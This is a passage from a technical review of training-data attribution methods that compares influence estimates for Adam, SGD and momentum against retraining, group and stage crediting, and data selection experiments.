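Training runs at about 95% of its normal speed while computing the fast scores, so Adam-based scaling is about as practical as the SGD proxy if the test data are available before training starts.

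The paper's correlations are easy to misread because they compare different things:

| Comparison | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Values from retraining with SGD and with Adam | 0.058 |
| SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam, according to the abstract | 0.11 |
| SGD-based scores and measured one-step effects under Adam | 0.74 or 0.84 |
| Adam-based scores and measured one-step effects under Adam | above 0.99 |

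The first number comes from the retraining experiment described earlier, which does not test any scoring formula.

The source of the 0.11 is less clear. It probably comes from a comparison that the main text and the figure caption describe differently. According to the main text, it compares scores from separate SGD and Adam runs, but according to the caption, it tests SGD-based scores against true effects under Adam. Only the caption's version would support the abstract's claim.

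For SGD-based scores within a single Adam run, the introduction gives a correlation of 0.74 and the results section gives 0.84. Both are far higher than 0.11, so the SGD proxy retains much of the information about one-step effects. The Adam-based score is clearly better, with a correlation that stayed above 0.96 for learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$.

The correlation above 0.99 means the formula accurately predicts the result of one explicit Adam update from a fixed state. For a small step, this mainly tests the linear approximation to the loss. The test measures the effect of only that update, not how well the scores predict the final model if the example were left out of training. If the test combined examples from different steps, the momentum term could also have raised the correlation, since it would appear in both the prediction and the measurement.

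Ding and colleagues also tested whether the scores could find the source of a rewritten text. They selected a training text, had a language model rewrite it to varying degrees, and recorded where the original ranked among the training texts when the rewritten version served as the test example. Wang and colleagues had run a similar test, with very different results for the SGD formula. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best:

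| Test text | SGD score, Ding and colleagues (of about 1,000) | Adam score, Ding and colleagues (of about 1,000) | First-order SGD score, Wang and colleagues (of about 320,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 166 | 3 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 150 | 7 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 193 | 97 | 32 |
| Similar topic | 233 | 69 | 146 |

The Adam score did much better than the SGD score in the newer test, but in an earlier test the SGD score had found nearly identical texts perfectly in a collection 320 times as large. The models and data differed between the tests, so ignoring Adam is probably not the only reason the SGD score did so badly in the newer one.

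Ding and colleagues scored 5,000 examples from SST-2, a sentiment classification dataset, removed the lowest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30%, and retrained a small language model. With AdamW, accuracy was 1.7, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points higher, respectively, than after removing the same number of examples at random. With SGD-based scores and SGD training, the gains were larger, at 2.6, 5.2 and 3.6 points.

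The smallest AdamW gain is only about three of the 872 validation examples. The experiment also tested each score only in training with that score's own optimizer, so it does not show whether SGD-based scores choose worse data for a model trained with Adam, the comparison needed to decide between the scores.

### Replacing stretches of training with averages

All of these scores leave out the indirect route. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes it in averaged form. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the gradients, Hessians and learning rate fluctuate around constant averages within each one. For SGD, a segment of $K$ steps then contributes

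$$\bar r = \frac{1}{N}\left(I - e^{-\bar\eta K \bar H}\right)\bar H^{-1}\,\bar g$$

to the estimated change in the parameters from removing $z$. Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\bar\eta$, $\bar H$ and $\bar g$ are the average learning rate, Hessian and gradient of $z$. Each later segment multiplies the change by its own $e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}$, which shrinks it most in directions of high curvature.

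In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the formula multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$. This factor is about $\bar\eta K$ when the curvature is low, because the gradient's effects at each step in the segment add up. When the curvature is high, the factor is about $1/\sigma$, because later steps have undone most of the earlier effects. With a single segment, the result is close to an ordinary influence function.

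For Adam, Bae and colleagues add a matrix $\bar P$ that scales the gradients and stays constant within each segment:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{N}\left(I - e^{-\bar\eta K \bar P\bar H}\right)\bar H^{-1}\,\bar g \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\left(\bar H + \frac{1}{\bar\eta K}\,\bar P^{-1}\right)^{-1}\bar g .$$

For Adam, $\bar P^{-1}$ is a diagonal matrix of typical values of $\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon$. Adam takes smaller steps on parameters with a large second moment, so the formula reduces the example's estimated influence on them. But the derivation leaves out the momentum buffer, and $\bar P$ stays fixed when the example is removed. SOURCE therefore treats Adam as SGD with a fixed scale for each parameter.

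Leaving out momentum causes less error here than in a step-by-step score. A delay of about nine steps matters little in a segment of several hundred, and in the earlier one-parameter model momentum changed the timing of an example's effect but not its sum over all steps. SOURCE also averages over random batch orders, so it doesn't distinguish an example in the last batch from one 20 steps earlier, and it estimates the average effect of removing an example rather than the effect in a particular training run.

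The constant-factor argument has a limit here too. Bae and colleagues trained some of their test models with AdamW and others with SGD and a momentum coefficient of 0.9, which makes the effective learning rate ten times the nominal one. This factor of ten doesn't cancel, because the learning rate is in the formula's exponent. With a nominal rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the formula multiplies the gradient in a direction with curvature 0.001 by about 10, compared with 95 at the effective rate. In a direction with curvature 1, it multiplies the gradient by 1 at either rate. Using the nominal rate would therefore greatly understate the example's influence in directions of low curvature. Adam's factor of $1-\beta_1$ already keeps its effective rate equal to the nominal one.

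SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints. Bae and colleagues used six, in three segments, for most tasks, which takes about six times as much compute as influence functions with the same Hessian approximation. SOURCE can also estimate how data from an early training stage affected a model that later trained on something else. Influence functions cannot do this because they do not separate the stages. The largest use of exact unrolling that Bae and colleagues knew of in 2024 was on a model with 300,000 parameters. *MAGIC* has since extended exact differentiation to Gemma-2B, but it needs much more compute per test loss.

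### How the optimizer changes which data are selected

When people use attribution scores to choose training data, the optimizer affects both the scores and the updates that follow. Fan and colleagues studied this with five optimizers on language models of 124 million and 720 million parameters. At each step, their procedure draws more candidates than the batch needs, scores them using the frozen optimizer state, and favors high-scoring ones when filling the batch.

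They prove that the expected advantage over random selection in one step is approximately

$$c_q\,\sigma_U ,$$

where $\sigma_U$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores and $c_q$ depends only on the fraction kept. The proof assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution and correctly predict the fall in validation loss. If the batch keeps the better half of the candidates, $c_q$ is about 0.80. Selection can therefore help only if the optimizer's scores distinguish between candidates, and Fan and colleagues derive two candidates per place in the batch as the best ratio.

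Under Lion, the optimizer's memory can make candidate examples hard to tell apart by their scores. Lion's update uses only the sign of a weighted mixture of old momentum and the new gradient. If a parameter's momentum is 1, and the weights are 0.9 for momentum and 0.1 for the gradient, a candidate's gradient must be below −9 to change the sign. Most candidates would therefore produce the same update and receive almost the same score. Fan and colleagues call this sign collapse and prove that the variance of the scores shrinks exponentially as momentum becomes more dominant. Muon has a related limitation, while AdamW's scaling by the second moment can spread the scores further apart.

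In 15 training runs, the selected candidates' scores exceeded the average by close to the predicted number of standard deviations, except that under Lion the margin shrank later in training. This confirms the statistics of the selection step, but it doesn't show that the scores predict the loss, because both sides of the comparison use the same scores.

The training experiments also varied the scoring rule separately from the optimizer. AdamW's rule worked best for selecting examples even when Muon trained the model, although other rules followed Muon more closely. A score can therefore help select examples that improve training without accurately describing how each example affected the model.

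## What is gained and lost by crediting groups of examples instead?

Many questions about training data concern groups of examples, such as all the text in one language or from one publisher. An additive account can credit a group directly, which takes far less storage than crediting each member first. But someone has to choose the groups in advance, and a group's share of the credit is still not the effect of removing that group from the training data.

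### Adding up the examples first

Suppose a partition places every training example in exactly one group. In the exact division of an AdamW run that Eichin and colleagues derived, the example $z$ contributes $-\bar G_s(x)\cdot\phi_s(z)$ to the prediction at step $s$. Here $\bar G_s(x)$ is the averaged gradient of the prediction and $\phi_s(z)$ is the example's own momentum after Adam's scaling. Since $\bar G_s(x)$ is the same for every example, a group $I$ satisfies

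$$\sum_{z\in I}\bar G_s(x)\cdot\phi_s(z) = \bar G_s(x)\cdot\sum_{z\in I}\phi_s(z) .$$

Summing this over all groups and steps gives the original theorem, which completes the proof. Crediting groups takes one dot product per group instead of one per example, and each group's total is still exact.

The momentum buffers of single examples add up in the same way, so a group needs only one:

$$m_s^{(I)} = \beta_1\, m_{s-1}^{(I)} + \frac{1-\beta_1}{|B_s|}\sum_{z\in B_s\cap I} g_{s,z} .$$

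All groups share the denominator $\sqrt{\hat v_s}+\varepsilon$ from the actual run. The second moment still can't be split into a separate part for each group, because $v$ also contains products of gradients from different groups.

For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, at four bytes per number, one buffer takes 6.8 GB. Buffers for 35 languages take 238 GB, however many texts each language has. Separate buffers for the 3,072 texts of a single batch would take about 21 TB. Grouping also means the software doesn't need a gradient for every text, since it can process the texts of one language together and get their summed gradient directly. Each text still passes through the model once, so most of the extra memory and computation goes to storing and updating the 35 sums.

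If the test questions are known before training, the software can compute the dot products after each step and keep only the current buffers. To answer a question that comes up later, the software needs either the buffers saved from every step or a replay of the run.

Researchers can merge groups afterwards by adding their buffers, but splitting a group requires recomputing gradients. Anyone who might want to compare sources as well as languages should therefore keep a buffer for every combination of the two. With ten sources, these buffers would take 2.4 TB.

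### What a group's total hides

A group's share can be near zero because no member mattered much or because large contributions cancelled. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, looked for such cancellation in a small network trained on handwritten digits. They drew 100 random groups, each with 10% of the training images, and divided each group into two clusters by the images' estimated effects on the parameters. In one group they examined closely, the two clusters had opposite effects on the loss for several digits. Across all 100 groups, the two clusters' effects on the ten digits were typically unrelated, with a median cosine similarity of −0.03.

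The grouping method therefore matters. In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared random groups with groups of examples that had similar gradients. The highest-scoring random groups of 64 contained about as many harmful examples as helpful ones. The highest-scoring group formed by gradient similarity contained only helpful examples.

Ley and colleagues applied grouping to TracIn, TRAK and influence functions. None of these methods tracks momentum, but the experiments show how much detail grouping can sacrifice before the scores stop being useful. One test flipped some training labels and measured how well low scores identified them. The table gives the results for TracIn, where 0.5 is roughly what random scores would achieve:

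| Group size | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Time for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.700 | 558 s |
| 16 | 0.650 | 0.704 | 59 s |
| 64 | 0.642 | 0.705 | 32 s |
| 256 | 0.529 | 0.707 | 24 s |

Grouping made the calculation up to 23 times faster on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy. On the digits, groups of 256 examples lost most of the signal.

Grouped scores were also much better for choosing which data to discard. When Ley and colleagues removed the 75% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest TracIn scores and retrained, accuracy was 74.4% with individual scores and 87.5% with groups of 1,024. On QNLI, a language task with two possible answers, the figures were 46.4% and 83.3%, so the model trained on the examples kept by individual scoring did no better than guessing. Grouped scores may have done better partly because large groups preserve more variety. The results for this test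 don't include random removal, which would help to separate the effect of variety from that of better scoring.

### Decomposing updates of a large language model

Eichin and colleagues used summed gradients to study EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model trained on 4 trillion tokens. They had 37 checkpoints from the first phase of its training but not the original batches, so at each checkpoint they performed one new update with a simulated batch of 3,072 sequences, drawn from 35 languages in the same proportions as the original data. They divided the resulting change in loss on unseen text, using 100 points along each step.

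The simulated batch changed the loss by $-6.05\times10^{-4}$ on average, and the decomposition reproduced this with an average error of $4.46\times10^{-8}$, less than one part in ten thousand. The calculation took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one H100, so the method is practical for single updates of a model this size. As in the smaller experiments, matching the total does not test how the method divides the credit.

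The study credited parts of the network and did not report a share for each language. Up to about step 60,000, most of the fall in loss came from the feed-forward layers, first those near the input and then those near the output. After that, the attention layers and the middle of the network became more important.

These results come from simulated updates, not the ones that produced EuroLLM. They estimate what a typical batch would have done at 37 points in training, whereas a run of 4 trillion tokens at this batch size takes roughly 300,000 steps. Adding up the 37 results would not show how much any language contributed to the final model.

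A checkpoint stores only the total of the old momentum, so that momentum appears as a separate term. Its effect on the loss changed sign from one checkpoint to the next. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the first moment is one source of the short-term oscillations that other researchers have seen in training losses. The evidence is limited, and it can't show how the term changes between consecutive steps, because the checkpoints are thousands of steps apart and their momentum buffers come from entirely different batches.

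### Correcting for skipped steps

The simulated updates leave out what each batch would have contributed to later steps through $m$. The geometric rescaling that Eichin and colleagues propose corrects for this by multiplying the batch's contribution by the sum of its relative weights over the $n$ steps until the next checkpoint:

$$1+\beta_1+\beta_1^2+\dots+\beta_1^{\,n-1} = \frac{1-\beta_1^{\,n}}{1-\beta_1} .$$

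With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the factor is 4.1 for five steps and 9.0 for 22, and it approaches 10.

The correction assumes that the learning rate, Adam's scaling and the gradient of the test loss stay the same over those steps. These are the same conditions under which momentum only rescales the learning rate. The correction also credits only the batch at the checkpoint, not the batches in between, whose gradients nobody computed.

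Eichin and colleagues did not apply the correction factor to EuroLLM. Assuming $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the factor would have been almost exactly 10 at every checkpoint, because the checkpoints were thousands of steps apart. It would have made all the batch contributions ten times larger without changing their pattern across layers. The corrected contributions would also no longer match the measured loss changes, because they would include the effects of updates that never took place.

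### Removing a group

A group's share is always the sum of its members' shares, but the effect of removing the whole group generally differs from the sum of the effects of removing each member alone. In the two-step momentum run with $\theta^2$ as the prediction, removing A and B separately lowered the prediction by a total of 1.109. Removing both lowers it by only 0.856, since the parameter then stays at zero. This joint effect matches the combined share only because the group is the entire training set. With any smaller group, the removal would also change the remaining examples' contributions.

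Adam's second moment is another reason why the effects of removing examples separately don't add up to the effect of removing them together. In the earlier batch with gradients of 3 and −1, the separate removals change the squared batch gradient by −0.75 and +1.25, which sum to +0.5, but removing both examples lowers it by 1, to zero.

Duplicates cause the largest discrepancies, because removing one copy changes little while the others remain. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived a formula for this in two-class linear classifiers. If the summed influence of $k$ identical examples is $\mathcal I$, the effect of removing them all is approximately

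$$\frac{\mathcal I}{1-kh} ,$$

where $h$ is the fraction of the loss's curvature in that direction that comes from one copy. If the copies together supply 90% of the curvature, removing them has ten times the effect that the sum predicts. Adding copies to a dataset has the opposite problem. The first copy helps most, so the sum overestimates the benefit.

Koh and colleagues also measured how much this matters on real data. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. Most groups consisted of similar examples, to make the test difficult. The summed influences ranked the groups very well, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but usually underestimated the effects. In a sixth dataset, written by paid crowdworkers, the worker who contributed the most examples (35,000) had a negative estimated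 influence. Retraining without those examples confirmed that they had made the model worse.

These good rankings are not guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data where the summed influence had the opposite sign to a more accurate approximation of the effect. Their regularized logistic regression has a single best solution, which any optimizer would reach if it ran long enough, so the experiments can't show how momentum changes the effect of removing a group.

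*MAGIC* does differentiate through the optimizer's updates, and Chen and colleagues note that one backward pass covers every possible group. *MAGIC*'s near-perfect results for a random 1% of the data show that adding up individual derivatives can work for neural networks. However, random groups are the easier case. Koh and colleagues expect the parameters to stay close to their original values after a random removal, whereas removing a coherent group, such as every text in one language, could move them much further.

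### Including interactions between examples

One way to improve on the sum is to account for overlap between examples. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a second-order correction to the estimated parameters, which improved the predictions for linear models. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, instead keep the linear estimate of the parameters and add the curvature of the test loss:

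$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f\cdot u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S .$$

Here $f$ is the test loss, $H_f$ is its Hessian, and $u_S$ is the sum, over the group $S$, of each example's gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian of the training loss. The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second includes a contribution from every pair of examples, which is usually positive if the two move the model in similar directions and negative if they move it in opposite directions.

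Heo and colleagues compared the estimates for groups of similar examples with the results of retraining, on six combinations of dataset and model. Their formula ranked the groups most accurately in all six, improving the correlation by up to 0.67 over the plain sum. Basu and colleagues' correction was unstable in the same tests.

Selecting training data by influence scores can work worse than selecting it at random unless the method accounts for overlap between examples. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of a pool of 270,000 instruction examples. The average score over seven tasks was 57.3 when they chose the examples with the highest individual influence, 63.0 when they chose at random, and 66.9 when they used influence but also penalized overlap. In a smaller experiment on digits, selection by individual influence picked most examples from a few classes. *Group-Level Data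 Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) reports a smaller gain for pretraining, where modelling group effects improved the benchmark score by 5% over methods that use individual influence.

Choi and colleagues found that adding up the individual influences of a group's members was less accurate when those influences varied more. To correct the estimate, they divide the group into clusters and adjust the weight of each cluster's contribution to account for the curvature lost when the group is removed. On a dataset of dog and fish pictures, with 30% of the examples removed, using two separate weights explained 94.5% of the variation in the reference values, compared with 89.1% for a single weight. The reference values came from solving a related optimization problem that penalizes departures from the original model, so these percentages don't measure how well the method predicts retraining.

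All three corrections start from influence functions, which describe how the best solution changes rather than what happens during a training run, and none of the corrections includes $m$ or $v$.

### Crediting whole stages of training

A group can also be a stage of training, meaning a series of consecutive steps such as pretraining or a round of fine-tuning. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a model would have turned out without a given stage. It works with SGD with momentum and weight decay, not Adam.

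Their definition of a missing step differs from removing its data. When a step is skipped, both the parameters and the momentum buffer stay as they were. If only the data were missing, the old momentum would still move the parameters. In the two-step momentum run, where the parameter ends at 0.925, the definitions give:

| Measure | A, or step 0 | B, or step 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example's additive share | 0.750 | 0.175 | 0.925 |
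| Final parameter with the example minus without it | 0.725 | 0.175 | 0.900 |
| Final parameter with the step minus without it | 0.725 | 0.425 | 1.150 |

The second step gets 0.425 because skipping it also prevents A's gradient from moving the parameter by another 0.25. A stage can therefore receive credit for progress that began with an earlier stage's data.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of a step without retraining. They start from the whole change the step made to the parameters and the buffer, and carry it forwards with a step matrix like the one for AdamW, but without the second moment. They then add up the estimates for all the steps in a stage to get the estimate for the stage. In the example, that sum is 1.15, but skipping both steps would lower the parameter by only 0.925. The sum is larger because A's push of 0.25 in the second step counts towards both steps. This double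 counting is minor in a long stage. With steady gradients, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and an empty buffer at the start, it amounts to about nine steps' worth of movement at the end of the run.

Changes in the later gradients are a more serious source of error. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

$$\frac{L\,D^2}{2}\,e^{2\eta\Lambda(T-t_0)} ,$$

where $D$ adds up the sizes of the changes made by the stage's steps, $t_0$ is its first step, $\Lambda$ measures how strongly training amplifies small differences, and $L$ depends on the smoothness of the losses. The bound grows exponentially with the number of steps since the stage began. The estimates are therefore most trustworthy for short, late stages, and the bound offers little assurance for pretraining, which comes first and changes the model most.

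Zhang and colleagues tested the method by retraining with one of three stages skipped. The table shows how well the estimates correlated with the actual effects across test examples. The comparison method adds up Wang and colleagues' data value embeddings, which assume plain SGD.

| Dataset | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | Plain SGD | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
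| | With momentum | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | Plain SGD | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| | With momentum | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | Plain SGD | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| | With momentum | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The method with momentum did better in eight of the nine cases. But the retraining runs reset the optimizer state after the skipped stage, so they could not test whether the method correctly follows momentum from one stage into the next. The correlations also compare test examples within a stage, so they don't show whether the method ranks the stages correctly.

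Zhang and colleagues tested that more directly in a further experiment. They divided a training run on the face photographs into ten stages and gave each a score estimating how much it taught the model to associate blond hair with gender. Skipping the two highest-scoring stages weakened the association, and skipping the lowest-scoring one strengthened it.

A training stage's score depends on its settings as well as its data. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate or the momentum coefficient partway through a run on handwritten digits, the scores of the later steps fell. Languages that appear together in every batch are easier to compare, because the same learning rate applies to all of them at each step.

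Crediting stages of training also works poorly for finding data that is spread throughout training. In a test with deliberately poisoned images, the scores identified the affected batches less well when the poisoned images were spread evenly across all batches. Each batch then contained a similar mix of normal and poisoned images, so grouping by time could not separate the two.

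## How well do the estimates match actual retraining?

An influence estimate predicts the result of a hypothetical training run, so the direct test is to carry out that run. Deng and colleagues did this for models trained with AdamW. They measured the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects of a random sample of examples by removing each from one update and repeating the rest of the run. They then scored the estimates by the rank correlation between measured and estimated effects, averaged over a set of validation examples.

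### Four models trained with AdamW

The test compared the two backward calculations described earlier: AdamW-influence, which follows both moments, and SGD-influence, which ignores them.

Two small networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, learned to classify handwritten digits in a single pass through 4,992 images, or 78 steps. GPT-2 trained further on 512 Wikipedia passages for 48 steps. Llama 3.2-1B trained on 512 instruction examples for 64 steps, and the effects were measured on dialogue summaries. The table gives the results at the highest and lowest learning rates in the paper's main comparison.

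| Model | Examples removed | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 200 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network | 200 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 50 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 50 | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
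| | | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Including the moments improved the ranking in every case, but the relative gains are a poor guide to how much it helped. The largest gain, 500%, was a rise from 0.015 to 0.090 in the convolutional network, where neither method is useful. The GPT-2 results matter more because the correction turned a weak ranking into a good one.

Deng and colleagues also ran the reverse check by training the same digit classifiers with SGD. SGD-influence then scored much higher than AdamW-influence, which supports the explanation that the optimizer is responsible. For the convolutional network at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, SGD-influence scored 0.808 and AdamW-influence scored 0.036. The same nominal learning rate usually moves the parameters much further under Adam, so these figures don't show that SGD runs are easier to attribute.

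The samples of removed examples are small. If the true correlation were zero, the measured correlation for a single validation example would typically be off by about 0.14 with 50 removed examples and 0.07 with 200. Averaging over hundreds of validation examples and repeating the experiment five or ten times reduces this noise, and most of the reported error bars are below 0.02. A random sample is still a weak test of whether a method can find the few most influential examples, since it may contain hardly any of them.

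The good results at low learning rates also call for caution. Adam moves each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. At $10^{-5}$, no parameter of the digit classifiers could move much more than 0.0008 in 78 steps, so these networks had probably learned little. The fully connected network's best score, 0.948, came at $10^{-6}$, where its parameters could move only a tenth as far. In the Llama runs, the learning rate was meant to rise for the first 100 steps, but training ended after 64, so the rate never reached the values in the table. The GPT-2 results are the most convincing, because $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ is an ordinary range for continuing to train a small language model.

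### Where the error comes from

Deng and colleagues divided the error of SGD-influence into three parts. Let $E_{\text{SGD}}$ and $E_{\text{AdamW}}$ be the errors of the two estimates for one example, and let $e_{t,z}$ be the change in the final parameters that AdamW-influence predicts. Then

$$|E_{\text{SGD}}| = \big(|E_{\text{SGD}}| - |E_{\text{AdamW}}|\big) + \big|\nabla\ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}})\cdot(\theta'_T - \theta_T - e_{t,z})\big| + \text{remainder} .$$

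The difference in brackets is the error from assuming the wrong optimizer, which AdamW-influence removes. The middle term is the error in the predicted parameter change. The paper attributes this error to linearization, which assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size. The remainder comes from the curvature of the test loss and numerical noise, such as rounding.

In the fully connected network, the remainder was small at all three learning rates tested. Once the estimates were corrected for the optimizer, almost all of their error was in the predicted parameter change. The share of the error due to assuming the wrong optimizer was largest at low learning rates and near the end of training, where linearization causes the least error.

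Besides linearization error, the middle term includes any error from AdamW-influence's use of the Gauss-Newton approximation in place of the true Hessian. It also includes numerical noise that alters the retrained model, because that noise changes $\theta'_T$, so the small remainder doesn't prove that numerical noise was negligible. For the convolutional network, covering only a random subset of the parameters probably added further error, since the correlation stopped rising and went from 0.791 at $10^{-5}$ to 0.767 at $10^{-6}$.

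### Learning rate and remaining steps

Linearization adds a small error at every step after the removal. The learning rate scales each error, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. In both digit classifiers, the error in the predicted parameters rose with the learning rate and was smaller for examples closer to the end of the run. When Deng and colleagues ranked only examples from the same batch, the ranking was almost perfect for the last batches, even at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$.

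In the GPT-2 runs, the correlation fell more with more steps when the learning rate was higher. Doubling the number of 256-token passages from 512 to 1,024 also doubled the number of steps. The correlation then fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at $10^{-5}$.

For SGD, Wang and colleagues proved that the error stays below a fixed limit, however long the run, if the learning rate at step $t$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ and its peak is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps in the run. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions and doesn't cover Adam.

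Retraining shows how large the error is, but it is too expensive to repeat for every example. Deng and colleagues therefore derived a proxy from quantities available in the original run. For parameter $i$ at step $t$, the new error has roughly the size

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\|\delta\theta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}} + \frac{[H_t\,\delta\theta_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right) ,$$

where $\delta\theta_t$ is the estimated effect of the removal on the parameters at that step. Adding these errors up over the remaining steps gives the proxy. Both terms contain squares, so an example with twice the estimated effect has about four times the expected error. The least reliable estimates can therefore belong to the examples that appear most influential.

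Deng and colleagues tested the proxy by retraining both digit classifiers at two learning rates, leaving out each of the 4,992 images in turn. The proxy's rank correlation with the actual error in the parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89. Some of this agreement must come from timing, since early examples have more steps in which to accumulate error. The test pooled examples from all steps, so it doesn't show how well the proxy ranks examples within the same batch. The test also measured the size of the error in the parameters, which can differ from the error in a particular test loss.

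### Choosing data a few steps ahead

Someone who uses influence to choose training data can limit the error by estimating it over only a short stretch of training. In the online selection procedure that Deng and colleagues propose, each step starts with a batch of random candidates. The software estimates how much each candidate would lower the validation loss $K$ steps later, and the model trains on the candidates with the highest estimates. Offline selection instead scores every example over a complete run and then trains a new model on the highest-scoring examples.

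Under Adam, a candidate's gradient continues to affect later updates through the momentum buffer. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a score that covers only the immediate update ($K = 0$) reflects just a tenth of the total weight the gradient will have through that buffer. The share rises to 69% with $K = 10$ and 94% with $K = 25$. A longer horizon also includes more of the changes in later gradients, but it accumulates more linearization error.

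The most detailed results come from training Llama 3.2-1B on 1% of Tulu 3, an instruction dataset. The table shows perplexity on a question-answering test, where lower values mean better predictions. The online methods used a two-step lookahead.

| Method | All weights, half the data kept | All weights, 80% kept | LoRA, half kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
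| SGD-influence, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Selecting data with online AdamW-influence gave the lowest perplexity in all four columns. Its advantage over offline selection was clearest with LoRA and half the data, and was within the error bars when 80% of the data remained. Online selection also matched or beat offline selection in three other settings: the two digit classifiers and Llama trained on a different instruction dataset.

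With LoRA and half the data, online SGD-influence also beat offline AdamW-influence, so a short horizon can make up for assuming the wrong optimizer. The high learning rate may explain this. When all weights were trainable, the rate was $4\times10^{-5}$, almost seven times the highest rate in the accuracy test on Llama, where AdamW-influence reached a correlation of only 0.276. At such rates, an estimate that extends to the end of training is probably poor.

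The best horizon also depended on the learning rate. Deng and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps with the fully connected digit classifier:

| Learning rate | Best horizon |
|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 5 steps |
| $10^{-3}$ | 10 steps |
| $10^{-4}$ | 25 steps |

One would expect this pattern if linearization error limits the useful horizon. At the lowest rate, the best value was the largest one tried, so the true optimum could be higher.

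The experiments don't completely isolate the effect of the horizon. Online selection scores candidates on the model being trained, whereas offline scores come from an earlier run on all the data. The online methods also had an extra setting, $K$, which Deng and colleagues chose by validation performance. They did not compare any of the methods with random selection, so the results rank the methods but don't show how much selection helps.

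### Is one repeated run the right standard?

The failures at high learning rates could mean that the estimates are poor. They could also mean that the measured effect is close to arbitrary, because training can amplify tiny changes, as it did in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues. One repeated run isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues defend the single run as the right standard because large language models often see each text only once, so the order of the data affects the result. Only a test that keeps the order fixed can show how an example's effect depends on when the model saw it. *MAGIC* adds an argument about what data can explain. Let $f$ be the output of a newly trained model and $\hat f$ the prediction from its training data. Averaged over random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data, the squared error is

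$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f) .$$

No attribution method can reduce the variance, because it comes from the seeds. Fixing the seed removes it, and *MAGIC* then predicts how one specific model would have turned out with different training data, which is what someone investigating a model already in use needs to know.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead treat a trained model as one random draw from the models that the same data could have produced. They define influence as the change in that distribution when an example is removed. The change can be measured as the shift in the average output, the change in its variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. In a small regression problem, removing one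 data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted it only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain, which no single pair of runs could have revealed.

The choice of measure changes which data appear influential. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used actual retraining to rank random subsets of two datasets by different measures. About half of the subsets in the top tenth by change in average were also in the top tenth by Wasserstein distance, but only around a tenth were also in the top tenth by change in variance.

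This view could also explain earlier reports that attribution methods can't predict the effect of removing one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network with 500 seeds to predict concrete strength, then retrained it leaving out each of four examples in turn. They estimated the effects by differentiating through the training run. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 for averages over hundreds of seeds. Four examples are too few for a precise figure, but the improvement with more seeds is what we would expect if noise had hidden a small but real effect.

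Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for this noise. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a method's predictions and the true average outcomes. If the test uses the average of $R$ retrained models, the measured correlation is

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}} ,$$

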